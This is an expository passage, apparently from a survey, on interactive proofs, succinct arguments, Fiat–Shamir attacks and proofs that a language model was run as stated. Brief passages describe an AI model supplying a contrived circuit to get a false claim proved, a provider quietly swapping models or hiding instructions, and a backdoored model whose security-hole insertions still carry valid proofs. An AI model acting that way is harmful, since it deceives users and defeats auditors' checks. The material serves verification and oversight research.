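The verifier's total time depends on how many times the protocol calls itself. Let ρ be the number of times T can be divided by λ before it reaches 1. A full chain of calls must shorten the computation ρ times. Each of these calls raises the number of claims by a factor of λ, and a call of the other kind lowers it again by about the same factor. Since there is always at least one claim, the number can never have gone down more often than up. Chen and colleagues count the possible orders of these calls, which gives the Catalan number

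C(ρ) = (2ρ)! / (ρ! · (ρ + 1)!).

This is less than 4^ρ. For ρ = 10 it equals 16,796.

A larger λ reduces the number of calls but makes each one take more work, because the prover must send more checksums. Choosing λ close to 2^√(log T) balances these effects. Then ρ is about √(log T), and the verifier's time is S² · 2^O(√(log T)), leaving out the dependence on the soundness error and logarithmic factors in S. If T = n^(log n), then log T = (log n)² and 2^√(log T) is n, so the verifier's time is polynomial in n if the memory is too. For longer computations, the formula grows faster than any polynomial.

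### The remaining goal

A doubly-efficient version of IP = PSPACE would cover every program with polynomial memory, however long it runs. Running times of n^(log n) are still far short of that. For n = 1,024, n^(log n) is 2^100, while a program with 1,024 bits of memory can run for about 2^1024 steps before it has to repeat a state.

Repeatedly applying a batch protocol to existing interactive proofs is unlikely to close this gap. The prover can send only polynomially many intermediate states at a time, so computations longer than n^O(log n) steps need more than O(log n) levels of repetition. If each level doubles the communication, log n levels multiply it by n, which is acceptable, but (log n)² levels multiply it by n^(log n). The approach would therefore need a batch protocol that proves k statements with almost exactly the same communication as one, which Chen and colleagues consider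 hard. They think direct constructions like theirs are more promising because they avoid this barrier, but they have not found one that handles longer computations.

None of these protocols is practical yet. In the 2026 protocol, the factor S² alone is about 70 trillion for a program with one megabyte of memory. Running the program directly would take less computation unless it has more steps than that.

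The constants are also large. The protocol sets d to at least 96 · σ · λ · log T for a soundness error of 2^−σ, and it sends the table openly whenever there are fewer than d² claims. A processor finishes a computation of 2³⁶ steps, or about 69 billion, in about a minute. For this computation, with a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰ and λ at least 64, d is more than 8 million and d² is more than 70 trillion. The computation has too few steps to divide into that many claims, so the parties would never use the checksums or the proof of proximity. The prover would send the program's state every few hundred steps or more often, and the verifier would save little or nothing by reading all these states instead of running the program itself.

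## Proofs that hold only against bounded provers

The GKR protocol and the batch proofs save the verifier time only on shallow circuits and on programs that need little memory. An argument, which has to be sound only against provers with limited computing time, can cover every polynomial-time computation. Besides reading the input, the verifier then does work that grows only as a power of log T, where T is the computation's running time. Some false statements have proofs that the verifier would accept, but finding one should take more computing time than the prover has.

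Proofs that are sound against every prover cannot always be this short. If the verifier's coins are public and the parties exchange c bits in all, a computer can decide whether the statement is true in about 2^c steps by going through all possible conversations. If every satisfiable formula with n variables had such a proof with c far below n, this search would be far faster than trying all 2^n settings of the variables. Goldreich and Johan Håstad published this kind of limit in 1998. This limit does not apply to arguments, because in an argument some conversations about a false statement end in acceptance, and the search would find them.

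### Kilian's protocol

In 1992 Joe Kilian built an argument from a probabilistically checkable proof. The prover has to fix this long proof before the verifier picks positions to read, but sending all of it would take longer than the computation. Kilian's prover instead sends a commitment to the proof, made with the hash trees that Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s.

A hash function maps data to a short string. As a toy example, let h(a, b) = a² + 7b modulo 101, and let the text be 2, 5, 3, 1. The prover hashes neighbouring entries to get h(2, 5) = 39 and h(3, 1) = 16, then hashes the results to get the root, h(39, 16) = 17. It sends only the root. To reveal the third entry later, it sends 3, the neighbour 1 and the hash 39, and the verifier checks that h(39, h(3, 1)) = 17.

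The toy function is unsafe because h(4, 0) is also 16. A prover who notices this can reveal the third entry as either 3 or 4, depending on the question. Two inputs with the same hash are called a collision. Every function that shortens its input has collisions, so a prover with unlimited time can always cheat. For a good function with 256-bit outputs, the best known search for a collision takes about 2^128 evaluations, or ten trillion years at a billion billion evaluations a second.

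The protocol has four messages:

1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a large family and sends its description.
2. The prover runs the computation, writes the long proof and sends the root of its hash tree.
3. The verifier sends a few random positions.
4. The prover reveals the entries there, with the hashes that connect them to the root. The verifier checks the hashes and tests the entries.

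If the proof has 2^40 entries, each revealed entry needs 40 hashes of 32 bytes. For 300 positions, that is 384 kilobytes.

The protocol is sound because a successful cheater could be turned into a fast method for finding hash collisions. Suppose we repeatedly return the cheater to its state just after message 2 and ask for other positions. If it always gives the same entry for the same position, the entries form a written proof of a false statement that passes the test too often, which is impossible. If it gives two different entries for one position, both lead to the same root, so the hashes contain a collision.

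### Micali's removal of the conversation

The verifier contributes only random choices, so in 1994 Silvio Micali had the prover compute the positions itself by hashing the statement together with the root. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had introduced this method in 1986 for identification and signatures. Changing any entry of the proof changes the root and therefore the positions, so the prover cannot simply choose convenient ones. The result is a succinct non-interactive argument, or SNARG, a single short message that anyone can check.

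The method works for any protocol with open coins, including GKR. Each challenge becomes a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. But this lets the prover make many attempts privately. In the sum-check example modulo 101, a prover claiming 13 instead of 12 can send a false cubic that agrees with the true one at three points. Against a live verifier, it gets one try, with a 3% chance of success in that round. With a hash function, it can try different cubics until one works, which takes about 34 attempts on average.

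Non-interactive systems therefore need a much smaller soundness error. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) compares the two settings for Flock, a recent SNARG. Flock's default configuration is designed to make a forger do about 2^128 work per round, while an error of 2^−40 is enough when the verifier sees every attempt. With an error of 2^−40, a prover working alone at a billion attempts a second could forge a proof in about 18 minutes. The paper's own system needs no hash function, because its verifier can return the prover to an earlier state.

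### Certificates and polynomial commitments

An argument of knowledge guarantees that the prover has a certificate, not just that one exists. Formally, if a prover convinces the verifier often enough, an efficient procedure with access to that prover can extract a certificate from it. The difference matters for a claim such as "I know a file with this hash", since some file with that hash almost certainly exists whether or not the prover has it.

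A polynomial commitment is a short message that fixes a polynomial of limited degree. The prover can later give the polynomial's value at any point the verifier picks, with a short proof that the value is right.

Polynomial commitments extend GKR to claims with certificates. The prover commits to the low-degree extension of the certificate, and the parties run GKR on a circuit that checks the certificate. The protocol ends with a claim about the extension's value at one point. The prover proves this claim by opening the commitment at that point, so the verifier never has to read the certificate.

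| | Interactive proof | Kilian's argument | SNARG |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computations** | Shallow circuits, or programs with little memory | Any polynomial-time computation, also with a certificate | The same for the general systems |
| **Communication** | Grows with depth or memory | Often hundreds of kilobytes | One message, from under 200 bytes to hundreds of kilobytes |
| **Assumptions** | None | Collisions are hard to find | Usually a hash function that behaves like a random one, or hard problems on elliptic curves |
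| **Who can check** | The verifier who drew the challenges | The same | Anyone |

A recorded interactive proof does not convince outsiders, because the verifier might have told the prover the challenges in advance. With a SNARG, thousands of people can check one message, so blockchains use SNARGs, as do most systems for proving neural network computations.

Nobody knows how weak the assumptions behind succinct arguments could be. According to *On the Complexity of Interactive Arguments* (Baril and Haitner, 2026), known succinct arguments rely on collision-resistant hashing, program obfuscation, discrete logarithms or lattice problems. Most of cryptography needs at least one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Baril and Haitner prove that the usual kind of reduction cannot derive one-way functions from succinct arguments, so succinct arguments might conceivably exist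 even if one-way functions do not.

### A GKR-based argument that accepts false statements

The standard proof that the Fiat–Shamir method is sound treats the hash function as a table of random values, whereas a real hash function is a short public program. Matthew Green warns in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) that such idealised models can make people confident in schemes that are completely insecure. In 2003, Goldwasser and Kalai had already constructed a protocol, deliberately designed to fail, that is sound when the prover and verifier interact but unsound when any actual hash function replaces the verifier's messages.

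*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard system that combines GKR with a polynomial commitment. In the non-interactive version, the prover hashes its commitment to get the point z at which the verifier will check the output. A circuit can compute the hash function too. The circuit in the attack computes the commitment to its own certificate and hashes it to obtain z before producing its output.

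A simplified case shows how this lets a prover get a false claim accepted. Suppose the circuit has two outputs and the prover claims that both are 0. The circuit outputs z and z − 1, which are never both 0, where z is the random point at which the verifier checks the extension of the outputs. That extension is z(1 − X) + (z − 1)X = z − X, which is 0 at X = z. The claim about the random point is therefore true even though the claim about the outputs is false, and the prover can follow the protocol honestly from there. In an interactive proof, the verifier draws z after receiving the commitment, so no circuit can compute it.

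Khovratovich and colleagues also show that for any circuit and any desired output, one can build another circuit that computes the same function but has an accepting proof of that output. Testing what a circuit computes would therefore not reveal whether it was built this way.

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier finds the result exciting as theory but expects no practical breaks, because the circuits are still highly contrived. That expectation is reasonable when the verifier writes the circuit, but a cheating prover who supplies the circuit can contrive one. An AI model that wrote a program and then proved its output would be supplying the circuit itself.

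One repair is to use a hash function that is too deep for the permitted circuits to compute. This conflicts with recursive systems, which save space by proving that earlier proofs are valid and must compute the hash function inside the circuit to do so. In 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed instead adding a specially designed computational puzzle to the Fiat–Shamir method. This defeats the known type of attack in an idealised model, but new types of attack may still be possible.

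Plain GKR, which has no committed certificate, has a better guarantee. In 2021 Ruta Jawale, Yael Tauman Kalai, Dakshita Khurana and Rachel Zhang proved that its non-interactive version is sound with a special hash function, if a certain lattice problem is hard enough.

### What the refuted hypothesis supported

The exponential time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-part conditions can be satisfied, needs at least 2^(εn) steps for n variables, for some constant ε > 0. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the algorithms OpenAI and Anthropic released in October 2026 take 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps. With the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent for a million variables is still about 97% of n.

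The sum-check protocol, GKR and the batch proofs remain sound because their soundness does not depend on any problem being hard. The security of hash functions did not rely on the hypothesis either. An attacker could look for collisions by writing the hash function as a formula, but for the widely used SHA-256 the formula needs tens of thousands of variables. The new algorithm's exponent would also be in the tens of thousands, compared with 128 for the usual search.

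The belief that some delegated problems have no faster direct algorithm has lost support. One example is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one text into another. For two texts of length n, the textbook method takes about n² steps. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that no method could take only n^1.99 steps if the strong version of the hypothesis were true. That version is false too, so their result no longer gives a reason to think that a near-linear verifier has a lasting advantage. The refutation does not by itself give a faster method, because their reduction turns formulas into texts, not texts into formulas.

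*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists other problems that now have subexponential algorithms, including Independent Set, which asks for a large set of points in a network with no connections between them. If the solution also has to be connected, the natural translation into a formula needs about n log n variables, and the new algorithm's saving is too small to make up for the extra log n factor.

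Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the hypothesis with an older and weaker one, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. It rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on formulas of length L, for any constant ε > 0, and the new algorithms are consistent with it. It still implies most of the old bounds on exponential running times, with slightly smaller exponents. For example, the original hypothesis implied that an interactive proof with open coins for 3-SAT needs at least on the order of n bits of communication, and the replacement implies more than n^0.99 bits for large n. But the replacement does not restore the n² bound for edit distance, and doubly-efficient proofs mostly deal with such polynomial-time problems.

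*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that unconditional lower bounds have become more important, and pursues them for constant-depth circuits. Such bounds leave open whether deeper circuits can do better.

### Elliptic curves and the SNARGs that use them

The refutation also led to an attack on a problem that many SNARGs do rely on. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Given a point G and a number k, one can quickly compute kG, the sum of k copies of G. The discrete logarithm problem is to find k from G and kG. On 28 October 2026, Akshima, Eike Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum posted a subexponential-time algorithm for this problem. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* that its expected running time for b-bit prime fields is 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)), and that the work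 gives no concrete cost for the common 256-bit curve P-256.

With the hidden constant set to 1, the formula gives 2^152 steps for 256 bits, more than the 2^128 that older methods need. The algorithm would need fewer steps than those methods only above 65,536 bits. The algorithm alone is therefore no evidence that anyone can break a curve in use.

The polynomial commitment that Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg published in 2010 fails if the prover can solve discrete logarithms. Its setup draws a secret number τ and publishes τG, τ²G and so on, for a public point G. The commitment to a polynomial f is the point f(τ)G, which the prover can compute from the published points without knowing τ. A prover who can solve discrete logarithms can recover τ from τG and then find different polynomials with the same commitment. If τ = 3, for example, 10 − 6x and 1 − 3x both equal −8 at x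 = 3, so the prover can commit to one and later switch to the other.

PLONK usually uses this commitment. Groth16, known for its very short proofs, has a setup with similar secrets. Both need curves with a pairing, an operation that lets the verifier check products of hidden numbers. Bulletproofs need no pairing or secret setup but rely on the same discrete logarithm problem. SNARGs that follow Kilian and Micali's approach, such as Flock, use only hash functions.

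Signs of a more practical attack appeared in early December 2026. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the US National Security Agency told operators to look for pairing-based cryptography and most 256-bit curves in their systems, and infers that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency already recommended larger curves in its older guidance. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports a rumour that 256-bit curves offer 85 bits of security instead of 128, and estimates that breaking a key would then cost around $100 million. On 4 December, int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) noted that no public paper described an attack and that the effect on pairings was unknown.

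Two days later, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers can attack the cryptography behind privacy applications such as Tornado Cash (Abrams 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). An AI-generated news item, Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026), identifies the affected elliptic curve as BN254, which many pairing-based SNARGs use. The warning concerns SNARGs more directly than the advisory does, because Tornado Cash uses them to show that a withdrawal matches an earlier deposit.

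A future break would also undermine old proofs. Someone who can forge SNARGs could backdate a proof of any statement, so a stored proof would remain convincing only if independent evidence showed that it existed before the break. A verifier who completed an interactive proof last year can still rely on the result, because no later discovery changes the chance that a cheating prover would have succeeded at the time.

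## Proving that a neural network was run as stated

Suppose someone gives a language model the list of connections in a network of 1,024 points, and the model replies that the network has no clique of four. There are three different claims to check about this reply:

- **Execution.** A particular model produced this reply from this list.
- **Formal correctness.** The network has no clique of four.
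- **Quality.** The reply is good by human judgement, for example because it explains the result clearly to the person who asked.

Suppose the model overlooked points 3, 17, 40 and 512, which are all connected to one another. The second claim is then false, and the sum-check protocol for cliques would almost certainly expose anyone who tried to prove it. But the first claim is true, and the provider can prove it, because the model did give this wrong answer. The third claim depends on a person's opinion, so nobody can write it as a circuit. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) makes a similar distinction between proofs about running a neural network and checks that need answers from outside the computation.

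The earlier protocols apply most directly to the claim that a network was run as stated, because running a trained network on an input, known as inference, is a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple functions.

### Turning inference into exact arithmetic

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies them by matrices of learned numbers, called weights, and applies non-linear functions in between. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score and uses the scores to choose the next token.

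The weights are usually fractions, but the proofs need exact arithmetic in a finite field. The prover therefore works with a quantised model, in which all values are small integers with a known scale. For example, suppose a model multiplies the inputs 2.1 and 0.7 by the weights 0.52 and −1.3 and adds the results, which gives 0.182. The inputs round to 67 and 22 in units of 1/32, and the weights round to 33 and −83 in units of 1/64. The sum is then 67 × 33 − 22 × 83 = 385 in units of 1/2,048, or about 0.188.

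The next layer needs small integers again, so the model converts 385 back to units of 1/32 by dividing by 64 and rounding, which gives 6. To prove this step, the prover supplies a quotient q = 6 and a remainder r = 33 such that 385 + 32 = 64q + r, and shows that r lies between 0 and 63. (Adding 32 makes the division round to the nearest integer.)

The equation is only convincing if the field is large enough. Modulo 101, the left side, 417, equals 13, so the prover could replace q = 6 with q = 0, set r = 13, and still pass. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for models with about 32 billion weights. The prover uses a 31-bit prime because graphics processors handle numbers of this size quickly. For every step, Solberg derives limits that keep both sides of each equation below the prime. The random challenges come from a larger field with about 2^124 elements, because a non-interactive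 proof needs a very small soundness error.

### Matrix products, lookup tables and attention

Let X be a matrix with one row for each token, W a matrix of weights, and Y = XW. If the same letters also stand for the extensions, then

Y(u, v) = Σ X(u, k) · W(k, v),

where the sum runs over all values of k made of 0s and 1s. As in Thaler's protocol for matrix products, the sum-check leaves one claim about X and one about W. The claim about X concerns the output of an earlier step, so the parties work backwards from the reply to the prompt, as in the GKR protocol. One weight matrix in Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, has 5,120 rows and 27,648 columns. For 4,096 tokens, multiplying by it takes about 580 billion multiplications, but the sum-check takes only 13 rounds.

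Non-linear functions and range checks, such as the one on r, are awkward to express in this algebra. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) notes that non-linear functions often account for most of the computation in a proof unless the prover uses specialised techniques such as lookups. In a lookup, the parties agree on a table of allowed values, and the prover shows that every value it used is in the table.

Ulrich Haböck's LogUp method from 2022 does this with fractions. Suppose the table contains the numbers 0 to 63 and the computation uses 33 once and 6 twice. The prover first commits to the values it used and to how often each table entry occurs. The verifier then draws a random Z, and the prover shows that

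1/(Z − 33) + 1/(Z − 6) + 1/(Z − 6) = 1/(Z − 33) + 2/(Z − 6).

The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry in use. A forbidden value such as 70 would add 1/(Z − 70) to the left side, so the two sides would differ for almost every Z. The prover can use the GKR protocol to show that it added the fractions correctly. If the table describes a function, each entry is an input-output pair, and a random number β is used to combine the pair into the single number input + β · output.

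LogUp fails if there are too many lookups. In a field with p elements, p copies of a false value such as 70 contribute p/(Z − 70), which is zero, so the check would miss them. Running Qwen2.5-32B on 16,384 tokens takes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times the 31-bit prime. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2^30 and has the prover commit to separate counts for each group.

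Attention, the part of each layer in which tokens draw on earlier tokens, needs both sum-checks and lookups. The model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. It multiplies a token's query by the keys of all tokens up to that point to get scores, applies an exponential function to the scores, and uses the results to take a weighted average of the values. The prover uses sum-checks for the two matrix products, which combine queries with keys and weights with values, and lookups for the exponentials and the final division. In Solberg's version, the model subtracts each score from the highest one before looking up the exponential. The table has no entries for negative differences, so the prover cannot understate the highest score.

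The number of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length. For 16,384 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B computes about 340 billion scores, across 64 layers that each compare the tokens 40 times in parallel. At this length, attention is about half of the work.

### Rounding in a different order

Providers normally run models with floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, (256 + 1) − 256 is 0, because the format cannot represent 257 and rounds it to 256, while (256 − 256) + 1 is 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order when the software or the number of simultaneous requests changes. A tiny difference in the result can change one token, and every later token may then change too.

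An exact proof therefore requires the provider to serve the integer model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. In Solberg's tests on a standard collection of texts, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions. The differences seem to affect accuracy less. Integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

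Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes proofs about the floating-point computation, arguing that providers run this rather than the integer model. The provider commits to a record of the intermediate values, and the proof checks randomly chosen blocks of the computation, allowing for rounding. Rounding errors don't accumulate from one block to the next, because each check starts from the block's recorded inputs.

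The default is 105 samples in each of three groups, or 315 in total. If half the work in a group is wrong, all 105 samples miss it with probability 2^−105, so a provider that makes 2^64 attempts to cheat this way has less than a 2^−40 chance of succeeding. This guarantee does not cover a provider that cheats on slightly less than half the work. Lowering the threshold to a tenth requires 2,073 samples in total, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

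### The weights are part of the input

The sum-check for a matrix product leaves the verifier with a claim about the extension of W at one point. If the verifier evaluates the extension itself, it has to go through every weight. For a single token this saves almost no work, because producing the token and evaluating the extension each take about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. With 32 billion weights, each takes about 64 billion operations.

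The comparison is even worse for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion per token, so going through all its weights takes over 20 times as much work as producing one token.

One remedy is to check many tokens together. The verifier needs only one value of W's extension, however many rows X has, so for 4,096 tokens it does about 4,096 times less work than the model. The model generates its reply one token at a time, but once the reply is complete, the prover can run the whole text through the model in a single pass and prove that each token was the right choice given the ones before it. Batching requests helps in the same way, but in Solberg's system the verifier has to see every prompt and reply in a batch, so a provider should not mix requests from different customers.

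The verifier can also evaluate the extensions of the weight matrices before the request arrives, as with irregular circuits, but it has to go through the weights again for the next proof.

In most systems, the provider publishes a polynomial commitment to the weights and opens it at the required point, so the verifier never needs the weights. This makes the protocol an argument rather than a proof, because it is sound only against a provider with limited computing power.

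The provider still has to do work on all the committed weights for every opening. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured this work in proofs of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and found that it hardly changed between inputs of 64 and 2,048 tokens. The work per token is therefore smaller for long inputs and batches. FlashProve, a system that Anthropic and outside researchers released in November 2026, proves 17 tokens a second for a single request and 111 for a batch of 24, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). With 1,024 tokens per request, 24 requests therefore take less than four times as long to prove as one.

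Opening a commitment can also leak the weights. Each of Solberg's proofs reveals the values at 153 random places in an encoded version of every block of weights. Someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could solve for all the weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights with random masks, but these run out after 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests. The provider must then make a new commitment, which takes about 39 minutes.

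### From digit recognition to 400 billion weights

Early systems could prove only very small networks. *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) used an interactive proof for networks with three or four layers, built from functions that an arithmetic circuit can compute directly, such as squaring. One of these networks recognised handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. zkCNN (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) uses a special sum-check for the convolutions in image classifiers. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), zkLLM (2024) was the first system to prove inference for a language model with 13 billion weights.

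The table gives each system's figures on its own hardware. The proving times leave out the one-time commitment to the weights.

| System | Model and number of weights | Work covered | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN, 2021 | VGG16, 15 million | 1 image | 88 s | 341 kB | 0.06 s |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | under 200 kB | 2.4 s (for 7 billion weights) |
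| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 221 s | 18.8 MB per request | 17–21 s per request |

Per token and weight, Solberg's prover is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM's. Its proofs are much larger because it uses hash trees instead of zkLLM's elliptic-curve commitment, which the recent attacks may affect.

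FlashProve covers the largest model, but its proofs establish less about the reply. Solberg points out that, by default, a proof shows only that one token was the model's first choice given the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard. FlashProve also does not check the random choices that models normally make between likely tokens, and it accepts replies that the provider has cut short. Solberg's proofs cover all generated tokens, the random choices and the rule for when to stop.

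zkLLM would need about 13 minutes to prove a finished reply of 2,000 tokens in one pass, roughly as long as it needs to prove a single token. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate of 18 days, which assumes a separate 803-second proof for each token.

Another way to shorten the wait is to split the model. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that many machines can work at once, and links the proofs with hashes of the values between layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random selection of layers, and reports a single run on Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. Sampling works well against a provider that uses a different model, because every layer is then likely to be wrong, but it can easily miss a change to a single layer.

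*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks an even smaller sample of the computation. The provider commits to all intermediate values and reveals those along a path through the network. On a model with 7 billion weights, committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove the whole computation. But a path covers only a tiny part of the network, so checking it does not give the same guarantee of exact execution.

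### Proofs about training

Proving a training step takes more computation than proving inference, because the prover must also account for how the step changes the weights. Existing systems mostly prove low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Xia and colleagues report that one such system, VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, and at that ratio a month of training would take more than 80 years to prove on the same hardware.

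*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this overhead by proving how the finished model performs, regardless of how many training steps it took. An auditor chooses some inputs, and the prover shows that the committed model achieves a stated result on them. For 13 billion weights and 512 tokens, the operations the proof covers take 131 seconds. This figure is the sum of timings from tests of individual operations on artificial data, so a complete run may take longer. The proof gives no information about which data the developer used for training.

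### Running the model again or trusting the hardware

Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 72 times per graphics processor, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load. Solberg's and FlashProve's figures are not directly comparable because FlashProve's baseline is an optimised server that runs the original model on eight processors.

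When a model's weights are public, rerunning it is often faster than checking a proof. Solberg's prover takes 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, so the computation itself takes only about two seconds. An auditor with the same graphics processor can rerun the integer model in that time, while checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. The proof is useful to people without such hardware, who would need about 45 minutes to run the model on one core at 100 billion operations a second. It can also save computing time overall if more than about 50 people would otherwise rerun the model.

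If the provider serves a floating-point model, the second run may not match the first exactly. TOPLOC and DiFR allow for this by comparing the two runs statistically. Both require the verifier to have the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. Song points out that customers of closed models have none of these. With several providers, the protocol that narrows a dispute to a single step also works, but only if the computation is exactly repeatable and at least one provider is honest.

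The main alternative for closed models is trusted hardware, a processor that contains a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about which program it ran. Xia and colleagues describe it as fast, but it requires trusting the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and its protection against physical tampering. The provider usually controls the building where the processor is kept. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the security guarantee for Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

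### What a proof of execution can and cannot show

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two main reasons for wanting such proofs. A service that forwards requests to different models could secretly use a cheaper one, and an attacker could change the text on its way to the user. With a proof of every reply, the user could detect both, but only if they know the right model's commitment. Anyone can compute that commitment and compare it if the model's weights are public. For a closed model, the user must trust someone who has inspected it, or can conclude only that the same model answered each time.

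Audits may be the most useful application. If an outside group tests a model before release, a proof could show that the model in service is the one that passed, and not a later version. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* gave this use considerable attention. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) apply the same kind of proof to the test results, so a developer can show that a model with secret weights achieved a published score. Neither proof shows that the tests were good.

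A proof also covers only the text included in the statement. The provider might add hidden instructions before the user's question, and the model would follow them. Solberg's verifier must therefore see the full input, while Song lets the provider keep the instructions secret but requires it to commit to them in advance. If the model uses a search engine or another tool, the proof does not show that the tool returned accurate information.

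When a model picks tokens at random, a provider could also cheat by generating several replies and sending the one it prefers. In Solberg's system, the seed for the random choices depends on a number the user supplies, so each request has only one valid reply. The provider can still refuse to answer and hope the user tries again with a new number, so Solberg suggests that users count the refusals.

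Razzaq lists another proposed use, in which regulators enforce limits on the pace of AI development by confirming that certain hardware is serving users. This would need additional evidence because, as Song notes, a proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, not which processor carried it out. The provider could produce the proofs on some machines and train a new model on others.

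The proof system may contain mistakes. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol correct in Lean, but Pogorelec reports they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Even a flawless proof system would accept a harmful model. If a developer had trained a model to insert security holes into certain programs, its replies containing those holes would still come with valid proofs.

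## Models that prove their answers to formal questions

A provider can prove that it ran a model correctly even when the model's answer is wrong. If a question has a precise specification, users can instead ask for a proof that the answer is correct, and then they don't need to know which model produced the answer.

### Proofs checked in Lean

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he had made with Levent Alpöge. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI fully formalised its results in Lean, and Buckmaster had Lean-verified proofs of the three results made public that day.

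Mathematicians can accept a proof written in Lean without trusting the person or AI model that produced it. Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. The Lean website describes a library of mathematics called Tau Ceti, for which people set the direction, AI systems write and review the code, and the kernel checks the proofs.

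The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intend. People have to check this themselves, and it helps if others have already written the statement in Lean. For example, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean's mathematical library Mathlib. It is easy to write an incomplete specification for a program. If a sorting program only has to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list is provably correct. The proof may also concern something other than the software in use. Amazon proves security properties of a Lean model of Cedar, its language for access rules, and then tests the production code against the model.

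The kernel also has to check the whole proof. A person reading one line a second would need 197 days to read a proof of 17 million lines. Computers are much faster, but preparing and checking a formal proof can still delay a result. According to Computational Complexity, Buckmaster held back another result on fluid equations because its Lean verification had not finished.

An interactive proof can be far shorter than the computation it covers. A Lean proof that listed the value of every gate in a circuit with a billion gates would need a billion steps, while the GKR prover sends about 1.1 megabytes for the same circuit. But Lean has no soundness error unless its kernel has a bug, and anyone can repeat the check years later without the prover.

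Because Lean's kernel is a program, one could also combine the approaches by using a SNARG to show that the prover has a Lean proof that the kernel accepts. Readers would only have to check a short message, but they would rely on cryptographic assumptions as well as on the kernel. Goldreich and Håstad's limit on communication makes it unlikely that interactive proofs without such assumptions can be as short in general.

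### Self-proving models

A model that scores 90% on an algebra benchmark may still be wrong about the question a user asks. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proposed training the model to act as the prover in an interactive proof. The model gives an answer, then replies to a verifier's questions about it. The verifier is an ordinary program that people have written for one kind of question and analysed mathematically.

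A model's verifiability is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer to a question drawn at random from a fixed distribution, such as the questions that users typically ask. A model is β-self-proving if this probability is at least β. If the verifier's soundness error is s, at least a fraction β − s of the model's answers are correct. For example, if a model proves 96% of its answers to a verifier with a soundness error of 1%, at least 95% of its answers are correct.

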